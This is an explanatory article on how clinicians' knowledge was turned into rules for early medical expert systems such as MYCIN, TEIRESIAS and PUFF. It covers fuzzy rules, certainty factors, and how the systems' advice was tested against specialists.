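# Turning clinicians' knowledge into rules for medical expert systems, and the difficulties met

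## What a medical rule base is and how its rules are written

A medical expert system is a computer program that gives advice on diagnosis or treatment by applying stored medical knowledge to the facts of a patient's case. Most such systems hold that knowledge as rules of the form "IF certain findings are present, THEN draw a certain conclusion." Researchers built the first of these systems in the 1970s, and for decades most of the rules came from questioning physicians. More recently, some rules have come from patient records and from language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text.

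Fox's *A Short Account of Knowledge Engineering* gives a simple example of a rule: IF the spleen is enlarged AND the lymph nodes are unevenly enlarged, THEN Hodgkin's disease (a cancer of the lymph system) is possible. A rule base is the full stored set of such rules. Many authors use the term "knowledge base", which can also include simple facts, such as that anaemia is a side effect of chemotherapy.

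A separate program, the inference engine, applies the rules to a patient's data. It can start from the data, apply every rule whose conditions hold, add the conclusions to the data and repeat. Or it can start from a question, such as whether the patient has Hodgkin's disease, find the relevant rules, and try to establish any missing conditions from other rules or by asking the user. The engine also has to resolve conflicts between rules. One of Fox's rules is that an anaemic patient needs iron; another is that anaemia with an enlarged spleen needs investigation. A patient with both findings satisfies both rules, and an engine that applied them without resolving the conflict might prescribe iron to someone with a serious undiagnosed disease.

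### Statistical programs and DENDRAL

Computers produced diagnoses before anyone wrote a medical rule base. *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis* (Warner, Toronto and colleagues, 1961) listed 50 findings and 33 diagnoses, one of them "normal", for suspected congenital heart disease, with a table of how often each finding occurred in each condition. For each disease, the program multiplied the disease's frequency among such patients by the frequencies of the patient's findings in that disease, then divided by the sum of these products over all 33 diagnoses. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The multiplication works only if findings occur independently of one another within a disease, so the team merged clubbed fingers into severe cyanosis (blue skin from lack of oxygen) because the two occurred together and would have been counted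 twice.

Two years later, Toronto, Veasy and Warner compared the program with three physicians over 202 examinations of 74 patients, in *Evaluation of a Computer Program for Diagnosis of Congenital Heart Disease*. The program met a lenient criterion, giving the correct diagnosis a probability of at least 1%, in 90% of the examinations, and the physicians met it in 88%. Still, the least experienced physician, a resident, met it in only 76%, while the program met it in 88% using the resident's findings.

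The statistical method worked, at least in a narrow field with good records. It was not purely statistical, since the team estimated some frequencies from the literature and their understanding of the disease where case records ran short. Fox's reservation about such programs is that a probability shows how strongly a symptom is associated with a disease but not how the two are connected. A symptom caused by the disease and one caused by the treatment may have the same probability.

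The other forerunner was DENDRAL, a chemistry program that a Stanford group began in 1965. It worked out the structure of an unknown organic compound from its mass spectrum, the pattern of fragment masses that an instrument records after breaking up the molecule with electrons. Its rules came from long interviews with specialists, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Computers, Artificial Intelligence, and Expert Systems in Biomedical Research*. In *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference*, Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum (1969) called obtaining this knowledge one of the biggest bottlenecks in the project and printed a condensed dialogue between a chemist and a programmer to show why.

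In the first session, the chemist explained that ketones, a common class of compounds, break next to their carbon-oxygen group, and agreed that the program could treat the resulting peaks as high. The programmer coded this. In the second session, the chemist looked over the output and remembered that the peaks from the two sides of the group differ in height. The program handled each break separately, so the programmer had to write new code. The team later had to rewrite the rule because, in real spectra of ketones with a methyl group on one side, the peak from that side was often nearly absent.

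Solving problems like these typically took weeks at the console, and even then the whole scheme might have to be abandoned. An elaborate hierarchy of subclasses had worked for ketones but failed for ethers, another class of compounds, so the team started again with fewer, broader categories. The chemists also learned from the work, as when a program generated 31 structural variants of the amines after one chemist had listed 30 and believed the list complete.

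### Why the rules stand apart from the program

The Stanford group learned to keep knowledge out of code while working on DENDRAL. In the earliest version, as the group recalled in *Knowledge Engineering*, the atomic weight of carbon was written into a function called WEIGHT, which returned 12 when given the letter C. Adding an element or isotope meant editing the function. The group moved such facts into tables, and later did the same with some of the chemical rules. After that, Buchanan and colleagues could try many changes in a session of an hour or two, and they spent most of that time on the chemist's decisions about the rules instead of on programming, as they had before.

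In medicine, the separation also lets a physician read and criticise a rule without reading the program around it. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* reports that when the same group turned to MYCIN, its infectious-disease adviser of the 1970s, a working prototype let the specialists see the consequences of the rules they had stated at each meeting. Davis and King argue in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI* that medicine also suits rules by its nature. In established areas of physics, a few principles cover most of what one needs to know. Clinical medicine has many separate situations, which suit separate rules, and no compact theory, either because nobody has found one or because the subject is too complex.

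The separation simplified knowledge acquisition, the work of getting knowledge from people, texts or records into a program, but by less than the group had expected.

The part of that work that involves questioning or observing an expert is called elicitation, and it usually involves two people. The domain expert is the specialist whose knowledge the system is to hold, such as a rheumatologist. The knowledge engineer questions the expert and writes the answers as rules. The intended user is someone else, who might be a ward doctor with no part in building the system. The engineer knows far less about the field than the expert does, and the Stanford group suspected that the vocabulary experts use with a novice is too limited for a program meant to perform at a specialist's level.

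### Uncertainty and vagueness

Physicians' rules usually have exceptions, and their wording is usually inexact. These are separate difficulties, but a single rule can have both. *Formal approaches to rule-based systems in medicine* (Ciabattoni, Picado Muiño and colleagues, 2012) gives an example from CADIAG-2, a Viennese system for internal medicine: IF urinary protein is strongly increased, THEN systemic lupus erythematosus (an autoimmune disease), with a weight of 0.2.

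The 0.2 is a rule weight that expresses uncertainty. The patient either has lupus or does not, but the doctor does not yet know which, and the protein alone is weak evidence. "Strongly increased" is vague. Even if the laboratory has measured the protein exactly, it can be unclear how well the words fit the figure. More tests can reduce the uncertainty about lupus but cannot show where "strongly increased" begins.

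Fuzzy sets represent the vague terms in a rule numerically. Zadeh (1965), in *Fuzzy Sets*, defined such a set as a class with "a continuum of grades of membership" from 0 to 1, whereas an ordinary set either contains a thing or does not. The membership function gives the grade for each measured value. A linguistic term is a word such as "fever", "low" or "severe" whose meaning is defined by a membership function.

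In an example from Ciabattoni and colleagues, the grade for fever is 0 below 37.5 °C and 1 above 38.5 °C. If the grade rises in a straight line between these limits, it is (T − 37.5) / (38.5 − 37.5) at temperature T, or 0.3 at 37.8 °C. Patients at 37.9 °C and 38.1 °C then get grades of 0.4 and 0.6, whereas a sharp limit at 38 °C would put them in opposite classes. In *Making it possible to measure knowledge, experience and intuition*, D'Negri and De Vito (2010) object to the cut-offs in intensive-care severity scores because a slight change in a value can move it into another category.

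The 0.3 is the degree to which the patient's temperature counts as a fever, not a 30% chance of fever, since the temperature is already known. Fuzzy values also combine differently from probabilities. In fuzzy logic, the values of A and B are enough to calculate the value of "A and B", but in probability theory they are not, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* entry notes. If half of all patients cough and half have a rash, the share with both could be anything from none to a half.

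### One fuzzy rule, step by step

A fuzzy rule is an IF-THEN rule whose conditions are fuzzy sets, and it sometimes has a weight. An invented example is "IF fever AND (cough OR breathlessness), THEN pneumonia", with a weight of 0.8.

1. The engine turns the data into grades, a step called fuzzification. A temperature of 37.8 °C gives fever 0.3. Suppose that the doctor rates the cough at 0.6 and the breathlessness at 0.2.
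2. It combines the conditions, with the maximum for OR and the minimum for AND. Cough or breathlessness gives max(0.6, 0.2) = 0.6, and fever together with that gives min(0.3, 0.6) = 0.3.
3. It applies the weight. CADIAG-2's engine takes the smaller of the weight and the grade of the condition, so pneumonia gets min(0.8, 0.3) = 0.3.
4. It compares the result with those of other rules. If another rule supports pneumonia to degree 0.2, the engine keeps the higher figure, 0.3.

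At 39 °C the fever grade is 1 and the result rises to 0.6, the grade of the cough. If the cough were also unmistakable, the weight would limit the result to 0.8.

Because the minimum counts only the weakest condition, at 37.8 °C the cough can worsen from 0.6 to 1 and the conclusion stays at 0.3. D'Negri and De Vito instead multiplied the grades for AND and used a + b − ab for OR. With their operators, the conditions above come to 0.68 × 0.3, or about 0.20, before any weight is applied. A physician who states the rule in words gives no reason to prefer 0.3 to 0.2, so the engineer has to choose.

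The 0.3 also changes meaning along the way. At first it measures how well the word "fever" applies, but by the end it measures how strongly to suspect pneumonia. Ciabattoni and colleagues concede that there is no single way to explain the numbers that CADIAG-2 attaches to diseases.

A system that ends with a weighted list of possible diseases can stop at this point. Others must give a single figure, such as a dose or a grade of severity, and need a last step called defuzzification. D'Negri and De Vito graded lung injury from 0 (none) to 3 (most severe). If the rules support grade 1 to degree 0.3 and grade 2 to degree 0.6, the weighted mean is (0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 2) / 0.9, about 1.67, which rounds to 2. In systems where the conclusion is itself a fuzzy set, such as "high dose", the engine cuts the top off each conclusion's curve at the degree its rule reached, merges the curves and reduces the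 merged shape to one number, often its centre. The user gets a definite answer but loses some information, since the mean is 1.5 whether the rules split evenly between grades 1 and 2 or between grades 0 and 3.

### Verification, validation and kappa

Verification means checking a rule base for internal faults. Two rules contradict each other if they have the same conditions but conflicting conclusions. One rule makes another redundant if both draw the same conclusion and the second only adds conditions to the first. A rule base can also have gaps, such as rules for a high and a normal blood count but none for a low one. A program can search for these faults without any patient cases, and the Stanford group found that it catches problems long before test cases would. The group also counted how often each rule applied. Some rules never did. In some of these, the conditions contained a copying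 error, but others covered very rare circumstances, and the group kept them. Flagged rules should therefore go back to the expert for review.

Rules can be consistent and still medically wrong, so a system also needs validation, which means checking its conclusions against clinicians' opinions or confirmed diagnoses. The answer that testers treat as correct is called the reference standard ("gold standard" in older papers). Toronto and colleagues had a strong one because heart catheterisation, surgery or autopsy had confirmed each diagnosis. Many testers have only the opinions of other clinicians, so they can measure only how well the system agrees with those clinicians.

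Raw agreement can mislead. Suppose a system and a clinician each judge the same 100 patients, each call 90 of them ill, and agree on 80.

| | Clinician: ill | Clinician: well |
|---|---|---|
| System: ill | 80 | 10 |
| System: well | 10 | 0 |

Agreement of 80% sounds respectable. But two judges who each called 90% of patients ill at random would agree on "ill" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and on "well" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, or 82% in all. Kappa corrects for this:

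kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Kappa is negative here because, as the table shows, the system and the clinician each classed ten patients as well but had none of those patients in common.

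If each had called 50 patients ill and they had again agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa 0.6. The same raw agreement can therefore give very different kappas depending on how common the illness is in the sample, so readers need the counts as well as kappa.

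## How MYCIN's rules were obtained from infectious-disease specialists

MYCIN advised physicians on severe infections by working out which bacteria a patient probably had and recommending antibiotics, often before the laboratory had identified the cause. The Stanford group built it during the 1970s, first for bacteremia (infection of the blood) and later for meningitis. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) described a program of 200 rules, and by 1978 it had almost 500. MYCIN was Edward Shortliffe's thesis work, and he served as knowledge engineer. The specialists included the physicians Cohen and Axline and, for the meningitis rules, Victor Yu.

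### Entering RULE200

*Knowledge Engineering* reproduces a session in which one rule was entered into the 1974 version. A knowledge engineer did the typing because the group was not yet trying to have specialists use the tools themselves. The engineer typed NR, for "new rule". The program named the rule RULE200, prompted for its conditions one at a time until the engineer left a line blank, and then prompted for the conclusion.

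| Typed by the engineer | Restated by the program |
|---|---|
| THE ORGANISM IS A GRAM NEGATIVE ROD | The stain of the organism is gramneg; the morphology of the organism is rod |
| IT IS ANAEROBIC | The aerobicity of the organism is anaerobic |
| IT WAS ISOLATED FROM THE BLOOD | The site of the culture is blood |
| YOU THINK THE PORTAL WAS THE GI TRACT | The portal of entry of the organism is GI |
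| IT IS PROBABLY A BACTEROIDES | There is strongly suggestive evidence (.9) that the organism is bacteroides |

Under the rule, a rod-shaped bacterium found in the patient's blood is probably a *Bacteroides*, a common gut bacterium, if it does not hold the dye in a standard laboratory stain, grows without oxygen and probably came from the gut.

After the conclusion, the program prompted the engineer to rate its certainty from 1 to 10, and the engineer typed 9. The program translated the rule into its internal code and then back into English, and the engineer typed YES to confirm that the result was right.

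The restatement differs from the original in three places. The program split the first line in two because it stored stain and shape as separate facts. It turned "you think the portal was the GI tract", a physician's opinion, into a plain statement about the organism. It also replaced "probably" with 0.9 and a stock phrase. The engineer could catch a misread sentence at this point, but the check did not help if the specialist's sentence was itself too broad or left something out.

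Vague words were a further problem. One of MYCIN's questions asked whether an earlier dose of a drug had been "adequate", and the rules that used the answer assumed that the user and the rule's author meant the same thing by the word. Rule authors could add a clarifying text, which the program printed if the user typed a question mark. The group considered fuzzy logic for such words but decided against it, as it recalled in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*. A user could already answer "Yes (0.7)", and the group thought a membership function would add more detail than the information justified.

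### Certainty factors

DENDRAL's rules had been categorical, so the group had not needed numbers for the strength of a rule. Cohen and Axline, however, said that findings "suggest" a conclusion or "lend credence to" it, and several such findings could bear on the same organism. The group first tried to combine the words directly, so that a few weak suggestions would add up to a moderate one, but it could not decide how many that should take, so it used numbers instead.

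A certainty factor is a number from −1 to +1 that expresses how strongly the evidence in a rule supports its conclusion (positive) or opposes it (negative). The group in effect asked specialists how much more strongly they believed the conclusion once they knew that the conditions held. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives the corresponding formula for supporting evidence, if one reads belief as probability:

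certainty factor ≈ (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

P(h) is the probability of the conclusion before the evidence, and P(h|e) is the probability after it. If the evidence raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the increase is 0.4 out of a possible 0.8, so the factor is 0.5.

When two rules support the same conclusion with factors X and Y, MYCIN combines them as X + Y(1 − X). Suppose that one rule supports *Bacteroides* with 0.6 and another with 0.4. The 0.6 leaves a gap of 0.4 below certainty, and the other rule closes four-tenths of that gap:

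0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76

Combining the factors in the other order gives the same result, since 0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) is also 0.76. If a rule's conditions are uncertain, MYCIN multiplies the lowest of their certainties by the rule's factor. If a physician were only 0.7 sure that the bacterium came from the gut, RULE200 would give 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.

Contrary evidence caused more trouble because the program at first added up the support and the opposition separately and subtracted one from the other. Eight or nine favourable rules could bring the support to 0.999, but a single opposing rule of 0.8 then cut the result to 0.199, and MYCIN treated any conclusion at or below 0.2 as unknown. In about 1977 Bill van Melle, a member of the group, changed the calculation for certainty factors of opposite sign to (X + Y) / (1 − min(|X|, |Y|)). The same evidence then gives 0.199 / 0.2, or 0.995.

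The certainty factors reflected how dangerous an organism was as well as how strongly the specialists believed it was present. One rule suggested treating for *Pseudomonas* in a patient with burns but left out several other organisms that can infect burns. The rules gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. The group later thought it more accurate to read the factors as measures of how important it was to act on a conclusion. It could in principle have recorded likelihood and danger separately, but that would have needed more precise answers than the specialists were willing or able to give.

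*Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) shows that the original definition of certainty factors is inconsistent with the functions MYCIN used to combine them. Shortliffe himself came to favour belief networks, which represent similar links between findings and conclusions within probability theory. He and David Heckerman made the case for them in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*.

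### The six-step cycle

Once the group had a workable framework for describing infections, the specialist and the engineer added rules in a repeating cycle:

1. The specialist tells the engineer which rules to add or change.
2. The engineer makes the changes.
3. The engineer reruns one or more old cases to check that the advice is still consistent.
4. If an old case now goes wrong, the engineer discusses it with the specialist and they return to step 1.
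5. The specialist tries the program on new cases until a problem appears.
6. If a substantial number of new cases show no problem, they stop. Otherwise they return to step 1.

The group found the cycle effective but slow, and built aids for most of the steps. For the third and fourth steps, it kept an indexed library of test cases, ran many of them overnight and recorded every change in the program's advice, so that the engineer could see any harm a new rule had done. But the group spent much of its time on work outside the cycle, especially in the early years. The engineers had to change the program to handle new kinds of knowledge, and they spent long hours with the specialists trying to understand how they approached diagnosis and treatment as a whole.

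The group had to qualify its initial assumption that the rules were independent enough for a specialist to write a new one without looking at the others. Some specialists needed to see the existing rules, mainly to choose a certainty factor, because otherwise they had nothing to compare the number with. Someone who sees that one finding supports an organism with a factor of 0.2 and another with 0.8 can place a third finding between them.

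The group had also assumed that specialists did not need to know how the program used the rules. But the effect of a certainty factor depended on the combining function and the cut-off at 0.2, so rule authors sometimes had to understand both to predict what a rule would do. The factors in the finished rules cluster around 0.8 and around 0.2, the smallest value that would still have an effect, which suggests that the authors took the function and cut-off into account.

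### The dispute over Yu's numbers

Both problems became pressing in February 1976, while Yu was writing the meningitis rules. Much of the evidence for meningitis came in small pieces from the bedside, so Yu gave many rules certainty factors of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.15, too low to establish a conclusion alone. Two rules of 0.1 combine to 0.19, which is still below MYCIN's cut-off, but a third raises the total to 0.271, which is above it. Yu had adjusted the factors to fit the cut-off and the combining function. Once the scale was fixed, he stopped changing factors when he disliked the program's answer and looked for missing information instead.

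The group argued about this by electronic mail, and the messages are printed in full in *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984), the group's book on the project, edited by Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe. Buchanan did not want Yu to depend on a combining function that the group hoped to replace. Jan Aikins asked whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without harming the system. She also reported a Stanford infectious-disease professor's warning that East Coast specialists would probably reject Stanford's numbers even if everyone at Stanford agreed on them. She thought that defining the numbers strictly would invite disagreement.

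Yu replied that this was a reason to do it. Lives were at stake, and the group should hear from any physician elsewhere who had data against a number. He granted that adding a rule to MYCIN was easy, but said it was much harder to justify the rule, or to find the fault once the program began to recommend the wrong treatment.

Bill Clancey raised the most fundamental objection. He argued that if three observations mean something only when they occur together, the specialist should say so in one rule, because otherwise a formula replaces a medical judgment. In a memo that March, he tested the idea on a nonmedical problem, whether to carry an umbrella. He wrote three rules that each seemed reasonable: a forecast of a 20% chance of rain supports rain with 0.1, many clouds support it with 0.1, and summer opposes it with −0.9. MYCIN's function combined these into −0.71, a confident prediction of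 a dry day. Clancey himself judged that the three facts together supported rain with +0.5, because clouds and a forecast of rain are much stronger evidence in summer, when people expect neither.

Van Melle's later function makes the result worse, about −0.88, so the fault lies in writing separate rules for facts that change one another's meaning, not in that detail of the arithmetic. Clancey concluded that he had assumed for too long that rules were independent because they looked like separate objects. He could see the mistake easily because he could compare the answer with his own opinion about umbrellas. With several hundred rules, someone would have to think of each awkward combination before it came up in a patient.

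### How much the exact numbers mattered

In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much MYCIN's advice depended on the exact values of its certainty factors. Using ten meningitis cases, they rounded every factor in the rule base from the original scale of 1,000 steps between 0 and 1 to a coarser one. A five-step scale, for example, left only 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

| Steps on the scale | Cases, out of ten, in which the list of organisms changed | Cases, out of ten, in which the treatment changed too |
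|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

Rounding the rules' numbers to five steps left the treatment unchanged in all ten cases, although it would have removed every distinction between 0 and 0.2, the range over which the group had argued. Yu had insisted in 1976 that the meningitis rules were sensitive to their numbers, but in this small sample the treatment they led to was not. The group told its rule writers not to worry about the difference between 0.7 and 0.8, and later judged that specialists had needed no more than four or five degrees of strength.

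The result depended a good deal on the field. One antibiotic often covers many organisms, so the list of suspected organisms can change without changing the prescription. MYCIN's chains of reasoning were also short, and a single rule often settled a conclusion, so the combining function had little effect. A program that had to name one best diagnosis would have been less protected from flaws in the model. Barclay Adams raised this doubt in a 1976 analysis of the model, and the MYCIN group accepted it.

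### TEIRESIAS

Randall Davis built a program called TEIRESIAS to take over part of the knowledge engineer's job. Davis (1979) explained in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* that specialists find it hard to say what matters about patients in general. It is far easier for them to look at one case that MYCIN got wrong, with all the facts and rules it used, and say what knowledge was missing.

Davis's demonstration starts with a patient whose blood infection MYCIN has attributed to *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas*. The expert objects that *Pseudomonas* should not be on the list and that *Klebsiella* and a species of *Proteus* are missing. TEIRESIAS then works backwards through the record of the consultation.

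TEIRESIAS first displays RULE184, which had suggested *Pseudomonas* partly because the organism's family was unknown. The expert approves the rule but says that it should not have applied here, since MYCIN should have recognised the family as Enterobacteriaceae, a group of mostly gut bacteria. TEIRESIAS next displays the two rules that could have reached that conclusion. One concerns meningitis in very young infants and the other infections caught in hospital, and this patient fits neither. The expert finds nothing wrong with either rule, so a rule must be missing, and TEIRESIAS prompts the expert for one that would identify the family in this patient.

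The expert types two conditions, that the infection is a primary bacteremia and that the culture came from a normally sterile site, and gives the conclusion a strength of 0.8. TEIRESIAS reads text almost word by word, so it turns the two lines into four conditions, and the expert deletes the two false ones. After a further suggestion from the program, described below, TEIRESIAS stores the rule as RULE383 with its author, date and reason, and reruns the consultation. All three errors disappear. Once MYCIN has the organism's family, RULE184 no longer applies, and another rule that had been missing this fact now produces *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*.

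The suggestion came from a rule model, a statistical summary of the existing rules on one topic. TEIRESIAS had built this model from six rules, recording which kinds of fact usually appeared in them and which appeared together. Those with conditions on the culture site and the type of infection usually also had one on the portal of entry, which the expert's rule lacked. TEIRESIAS pointed this out and, when the expert agreed to add the condition, took the value "GI" from the patient's record. Davis admitted that this was only a plausible guess, since the correct condition might be more general.

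TEIRESIAS also used the models to interpret the expert's English. It generated every reading the words allowed and scored each on the wording and, more heavily, on its fit with the model. The program tended, as Davis put it, to "hear what it expects to hear". This works if the existing rules are sound and typical of those to come. Otherwise, the models bias each new rule towards the old mistakes. TEIRESIAS could also rank the models by strength and ask for rules where they were weakest, but it could not determine how many rules a topic needed.

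The demonstration shows that the method can work, but the conditions were favourable. Davis had created the fault by deleting an existing rule, so one new rule was certain to be enough, and the program's log lists the expert as "Dr. Davis".

The infectious-disease specialists never used all of TEIRESIAS routinely. The group still considered the experiment a success, and its later accounts suggest several reasons why the specialists did not adopt the program. TEIRESIAS handled one missing rule at a time, which suits a nearly finished rule base. Early on, whole areas are missing, and there are too few rules to build models from. Specialists also had to understand MYCIN's reasoning to correct it, and the group came to think it had underestimated how much an expert needs to know about the whole system. Experts also seemed to have less time to spare as the subject grew more complex. The group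 called its attempts to depend less on knowledge engineers "largely unsuccessful".

None of the MYCIN group's tools helped specialists with different concepts to agree. The best remedy the group found was to put one person, whom it called a "czar", in charge of keeping the rule base consistent. By 1977 the medical collaborators were moving on, and the group stopped work on the infectious-disease rules in 1978, although outside specialists had rated the program's advice highly.

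### EMYCIN and PUFF

In the autumn of 1974 van Melle tested MYCIN's inference engine on another subject by replacing the medical rules with fifteen about a car's horn circuit, taken from a 1975 Pontiac service manual. The engine worked, but the group reported in *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* that the trial exposed places where the code was still specific to medicine, such as its use of "organism" to mean any cause. The general version became EMYCIN, for "Essential MYCIN", and incorporated much of TEIRESIAS to help people build new systems.

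Better tools speeded up the writing of rules considerably. In *Experience Using EMYCIN*, Bennett and Engelmore (1981) estimated that the first 170 rules of SACON, an adviser on structural engineering, took about four hours each. CLOT, a later adviser on bleeding disorders built with better tools, took about one hour per rule, and its 60 rules were ready in three days. But CLOT's knowledge came from a third-year medical student and no specialist had yet refined it, so the figure covers only a first draft.

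The biggest advances on SACON came when the engineer "played EMYCIN" by naming a goal, asking the expert for a rule that would settle it, and then asking about each fact the rule needed, as the program would. The expert supplied rules in an order the program could use and learned how the program worked. Bennett and Engelmore warned that without an agreed goal and an outline of the reasoning, experts usually produce a confused and unusable web of facts.

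PUFF, the best known of the medical systems built with EMYCIN, interprets lung-function tests. In these tests, a patient breathes through a tube into an instrument that measures the volume and flow of air. Lung physiologists at Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco had wanted such a program for years but had struggled to write their criteria as a step-by-step procedure. They found it easier to state them as rules.

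Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the first 55 rules came from one physiologist in less than 50 hours of contact, with the help of 100 cases chosen to span the range of lung disease. He wrote that no textbook contained them. Under one rule, four findings together are strong evidence (0.9) for emphysema: at least mild obstruction of the airways, at least mildly impaired transfer of gas into the blood, a total lung capacity of 110% or more of the predicted value, and an unusually large share of air left in the lungs after breathing out. The engineers coded each rule as it emerged and ran more cases. Gaps and wrong diagnoses sometimes surprised or frustrated the physiologist, whose corrections became further rules.

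*PUFF* (Aikins, Kunz and colleagues, 1983) describes how the physiologist and the engineers revised the rules against 107 cases until the physiologist was satisfied with the program's interpretations. They then froze the rules and compared PUFF with two physicians on 144 new cases, counting severity grades as agreeing if they differed by no more than one step.

| Pair compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
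| PUFF and the physiologist who supplied its rules | 96% |
| PUFF and a physician from another centre | 89% |
| The two physicians | 92% |

These percentages are based on a lenient criterion and are not corrected for chance. Still, PUFF agreed with the outside physician almost as often as its own expert did. It agreed most with its own expert, as one would expect of a program built to reproduce one person's judgment.

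PUFF was easier to build than MYCIN for several reasons. Its field was small, whereas MYCIN's results often suffered because its knowledge base didn't cover the other diseases its patients had. A single laboratory supplied nearly all of PUFF's data, which were reliable and already on a computer. The physiologists also worded their reports in much the same way from case to case. And since PUFF's rules came from one person, nobody had to reconcile different specialists' certainty factors.

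The hospital put a rewritten version of PUFF into daily use in 1979, and by 1983 it had interpreted more than 4,000 cases. Physicians accepted about 85% of its reports unchanged, and most of their additions compared the results with earlier visits, which PUFF could not represent. This version had grown to 400 rules. Aikins and her colleagues found that even in this narrow field, changing one rule sometimes unexpectedly altered the effect of others.

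## Testing the advice of early systems against specialists

By 1973 the Stanford group had run about a hundred bacteremia cases through MYCIN, correcting the rules whenever the advice was wrong. Cohen and Axline grew more impressed at each weekly meeting. But critics had often faulted work in artificial intelligence and medical computing for relying on anecdotal praise, and the group wanted better evidence than its own collaborators' approval. Shortliffe designed a formal test, and two more followed during the 1970s. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter in the group's 1984 book, describes all three tests and what went wrong with them.

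### Study 1 and Study 2

In Study 1, which Shortliffe reported in 1974, five faculty members and fellows from Stanford's infectious-disease division judged MYCIN's advice on 15 cases. Each worked through the first case at the terminal to get a feel for the program, then read printouts of MYCIN's questions and advice for the other 14. The printouts also included questions for the evaluators about whether the patient needed treatment, which organisms in the cultures mattered, what those organisms were, whether the drugs covered the likely ones, and how good the consultation was overall.

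The program's approval rating was just under 75%. That seemed too low for a truly expert program, but nobody knew what a human specialist would have scored. The five evaluators complained that a typescript gave them no real feel for the patient, and they wondered how the program could manage with so little information. They also knew they were judging a computer, and the developers saw signs that they held it to different, perhaps stricter, standards than a human consultant. All five worked at Stanford, where the program had been built. Prescribing habits and bacterial resistance to drugs vary by region, so critics wanted opinions from elsewhere.

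Study 2, in the mid-1970s, had ten evaluators, five of them from other centres, who were paid a small fee. Each received copies of the charts of 15 bacteremia patients up to the point where a doctor had to choose treatment. The group had considerably refined the rules since Study 1, yet approval was again about 75%. Some evaluators took more than a year to return the forms, even though these were mostly checklists.

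The evaluators still knew the advice came from a computer. One doubted that a computer could sense how sick a patient was, and thought that judging this required seeing the patient. This evaluator had not seen the patient either, so the objection was partly to computers giving medical advice at all.

The 75% approval could mean that MYCIN's rules gave poor advice in about a quarter of cases, or that specialists would have rejected about a quarter of anyone's advice. Neither study could show which was true, because nobody had rated a human prescriber in the same way.

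### Study 3

The group designed its third study, on meningitis, to settle that question. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules chose ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, 1979). The cases had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections, with no more than three viral ones. MYCIN received only a written summary of each case, and the group did not change the program.

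The same summaries went to five Stanford infectious-disease faculty members, a fellow in the specialty, a resident and a medical student, none of them connected with the project. They could consult any reference book and had no time limit. The treatment that the county hospital's doctors had actually given was also included, so there were nine human prescribers besides MYCIN.

Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on the management of meningitis, then judged the prescriptions, which were presented in random order and a standard format. They did not know that one prescriber was a computer. For each case, they wrote down their own treatment, then rated each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable.

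| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases, out of 10, in which most evaluators accepted the treatment | Cases, out of 10, in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious-disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
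| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but its lead of two ratings out of 80 over the best faculty member is too small to show that it was better. The low scores of the student and the resident suggest that the evaluators could recognise less experienced prescribing without knowing whose it was.

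Yu and colleagues attributed the result partly to the thoroughness of the rule base. Once a rare disease is in the rules, the program checks for it every time. Five of the seven missed organisms in the table come from one case of tuberculous meningitis, in which the prescribers gave the wrong drugs or none. MYCIN's rules used a subtle clue, a week of headache and other neurological symptoms before admission.

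The study used only ten cases because each evaluator had to rate 100 prescriptions. MYCIN worked from a carefully prepared summary, so the study tested its rules but not whether a busy ward doctor would answer the program's questions accurately.

### Why 75% came to look like a ceiling

Before Study 3, the group had thought that MYCIN should not be used on patients until a majority of experts approved its advice in at least 90% of cases. By the same measure, the Stanford faculty members scored only 30–50% on the meningitis cases. *The Problem of Evaluation* puts the best faculty ratings higher, at 70–80%, but 90% was unrealistic by either account.

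In the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, the specialists disagreed about how many possible organisms to cover before the laboratory had identified the one responsible. In one case, a meningococcal infection, four evaluators prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN had. The other four added chloramphenicol until the organism was identified, and they rated penicillin alone unacceptable. In the other two cases MYCIN again chose penicillin, and most evaluators wanted two drugs. In all three, MYCIN's prescription would have worked against the organism eventually found.

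Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, measured this disagreement in 1979. Three, four or five of the eight evaluators accepted 53 of the 100 prescriptions, so these had no two-thirds majority either way. On average, two evaluators agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59.1% of the time. The evaluators accepted 53.5% of prescriptions overall, and two judges accepting that share at random would agree about 50% of the time. This gives a kappa of roughly 0.18, not far above chance.

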